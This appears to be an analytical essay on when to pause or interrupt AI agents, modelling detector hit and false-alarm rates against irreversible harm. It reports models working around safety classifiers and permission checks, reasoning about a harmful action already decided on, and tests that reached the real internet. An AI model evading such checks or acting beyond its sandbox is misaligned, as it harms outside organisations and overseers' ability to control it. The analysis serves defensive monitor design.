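Suppose someone stops every run once and has the agent reconsider, and this fixes 20% of the runs that would have failed but causes 10% of the others to fail. Interrupting then raises the overall success rate only if the agent would otherwise fail more than a third of the time (0.1 / 0.3). Success rises from 50% to 55% for an agent that fails half the time, but falls from 80% to 76% for one that fails a fifth of the time.

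Here p covers all runs, not just flagged ones, so r and d already include the effects of the critic's misses and false alarms.

The critic in the study had a high AUROC, 0.94, for predicting failure. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, even the least harmful version of this intervention lowered the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5%. GLM-4.7's success rate stayed level at best, and Qwen-3-8B's fell by at least 2.3 percentage points.

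One reason may be that the AUROC overstated the critic's predictive ability. The test samples came from only 21 tasks, and when they are pooled, a critic can score well by recognising hard tasks. But Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even a perfect critic would have gained at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because agents often fail to make good use of a correction mid-run.

Interruptions helped slightly on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which the agent usually failed. A pilot with Qwen-3-8B gave a failure rate of about 89%, with r at 12% and d at 56%. These values of r and d put the threshold at 82%, below the failure rate, so the formula predicts a gain. In the full test, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. At the full test's failure rate of 94%, the pilot's r and d would have predicted a gain of about eight points instead of three. The pilot predicted the direction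 of the effect better than its size because each pass through its 50 tasks contained only about five successful runs, too few to measure d precisely.

To see what a detector adds, it helps to separate its accuracy from the effect of an interruption. Let h be its hit rate, the share of failing runs it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs it flags. Now let r and d describe only the runs that the system actually interrupts. Then

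change = p · h · r − (1 − p) · f · d

p\* = f · d / (h · r + f · d)

With r = 0.2 and d = 0.1 as before, different detectors give very different thresholds:

| Detector | h | f | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, every run stopped | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Sinha's exposure probe, all runs | 1 | 0.84 | 30% |
| A detector with a Youden's J of 53 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 7% |
| A detector as accurate as Claude's self-assessment of misuse | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.6% |

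The exposure probe catches every unsafe run but is hardly better than stopping every run. A higher ratio of the hit rate h to the false-alarm rate f lowers the threshold, so for rare failures it helps more to cut false alarms than to catch the last few cases. The table combines values from unrelated studies. It also assumes that an interruption works equally well on every flagged run, though it may work least well on the failures that are easiest to detect.

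### When the harm cannot be undone

So far, a rescued run and a ruined run have counted equally. This is reasonable for a wrong answer to a search question, but not when one outcome is a deleted archive and the other is a short delay. For irreversible harm, let p be the share of proposed actions that would cause it, and L the loss from one such action. Let c be the cost of a needless pause, and v the chance that the check after a pause stops a harmful action. Pausing pays when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the expected cost of false alarms:

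p · h · v · L > (1 − p) · f · c

p\* = f · c / (h · v · L + f · c)

This leaves out the cost of pausing before a truly harmful action, which is tiny compared with L.

Suppose a pause takes one minute of a reviewer's time, a harmful action is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of work, and the reviewer always recognises one. Pausing before every action is then worthwhile if more than about one action in 10,000 is harmful. If the agent instead pauses only when a detector flags an action, and the detector flags 78% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, the threshold drops to about one in 780,000.

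Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use and found that it worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Few of those cases may have been irreversible, but suppose that 0.01% of a million actions, or 100, were. The detector would catch 78 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, which would be more than 99% of all its alarms. Reviewers would spend 167 hours on the false alarms but would prevent a loss equal to 13,000 hours of work. A detector can therefore be well worth using before irreversible actions even if it would be useless for improving an agent's success rate.

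This conclusion depends on what happens during the pause. Vasudev and colleagues' agents did worse because the system undid their actions or put warnings into their context. If a person approves a call and the software runs it unchanged, the agent continues as it would have without the pause, so pausing should do little harm to runs that were going well. Delay does harm some actions, such as the second half of a transfer between two databases. A reviewer who sees 128 false alarms for every real one may also start approving calls without reading them, which lowers v.

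Another option is to have the model think again before the call runs. Anthropic cut transcripts off just before a destructive action and had Mythos Preview continue each one many times. The model was generally less likely to take the action when it deliberated first, apparently because the risks became more prominent in its reasoning. This uses only some extra tokens, but it cannot replace an outside check. In some transcripts behind the September card, the model reasoned at length about a harmful action even though internal readings suggested it had already decided to take it.

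Amplifying a model's internal features for danger has less predictable effects. In one transcript, strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made Mythos Preview more likely to stop and refuse. In some other cases, moderately strengthening such a feature made the unwanted action more common, and only a larger increase led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the action and its wrongness, so a moderate increase may mainly activate the representation of the action.

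### Tests that reached the real internet

A timely pause in the four security-test incidents would have required earlier detection. Anthropic identified the transcripts of the January incident at least six months after it happened, and an alarm that late would get no credit under StepSafe's standard.

An earlier check could have looked for the same traces as the first stage of Anthropic's later search, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. These often appear in a call before the software runs it, so a monitor could pause the agent when it finds one.

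By StepSafe's standard, an alarm after two months gets no credit, because the submission was the last preventable step. It might have been caught in time without a probe. A call that sends a form to an outside website is visible before the software runs it, and the agent's log shows a restriction it has just run into. Either could trigger a pause.

A narrower trigger would pause the agent only before calls to real outside systems. These tests were supposed to run without internet access, so any such call was a mistake, whatever the model believed. The trigger should therefore cause few false alarms. A false alarm would only delay a test, while a missed call could harm an organisation that never agreed to take part.

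A broader measure is to cut the connection to outside systems and verify that it is cut before a test starts. In the formula, this sets both h and f to 1 for every action that would reach an outside system. It needs no detector or forecast, but it rules out any test that depends on the live web. Pausing only before calls that send something to an outsider would allow more of those tests, provided someone reviews the calls before they run.
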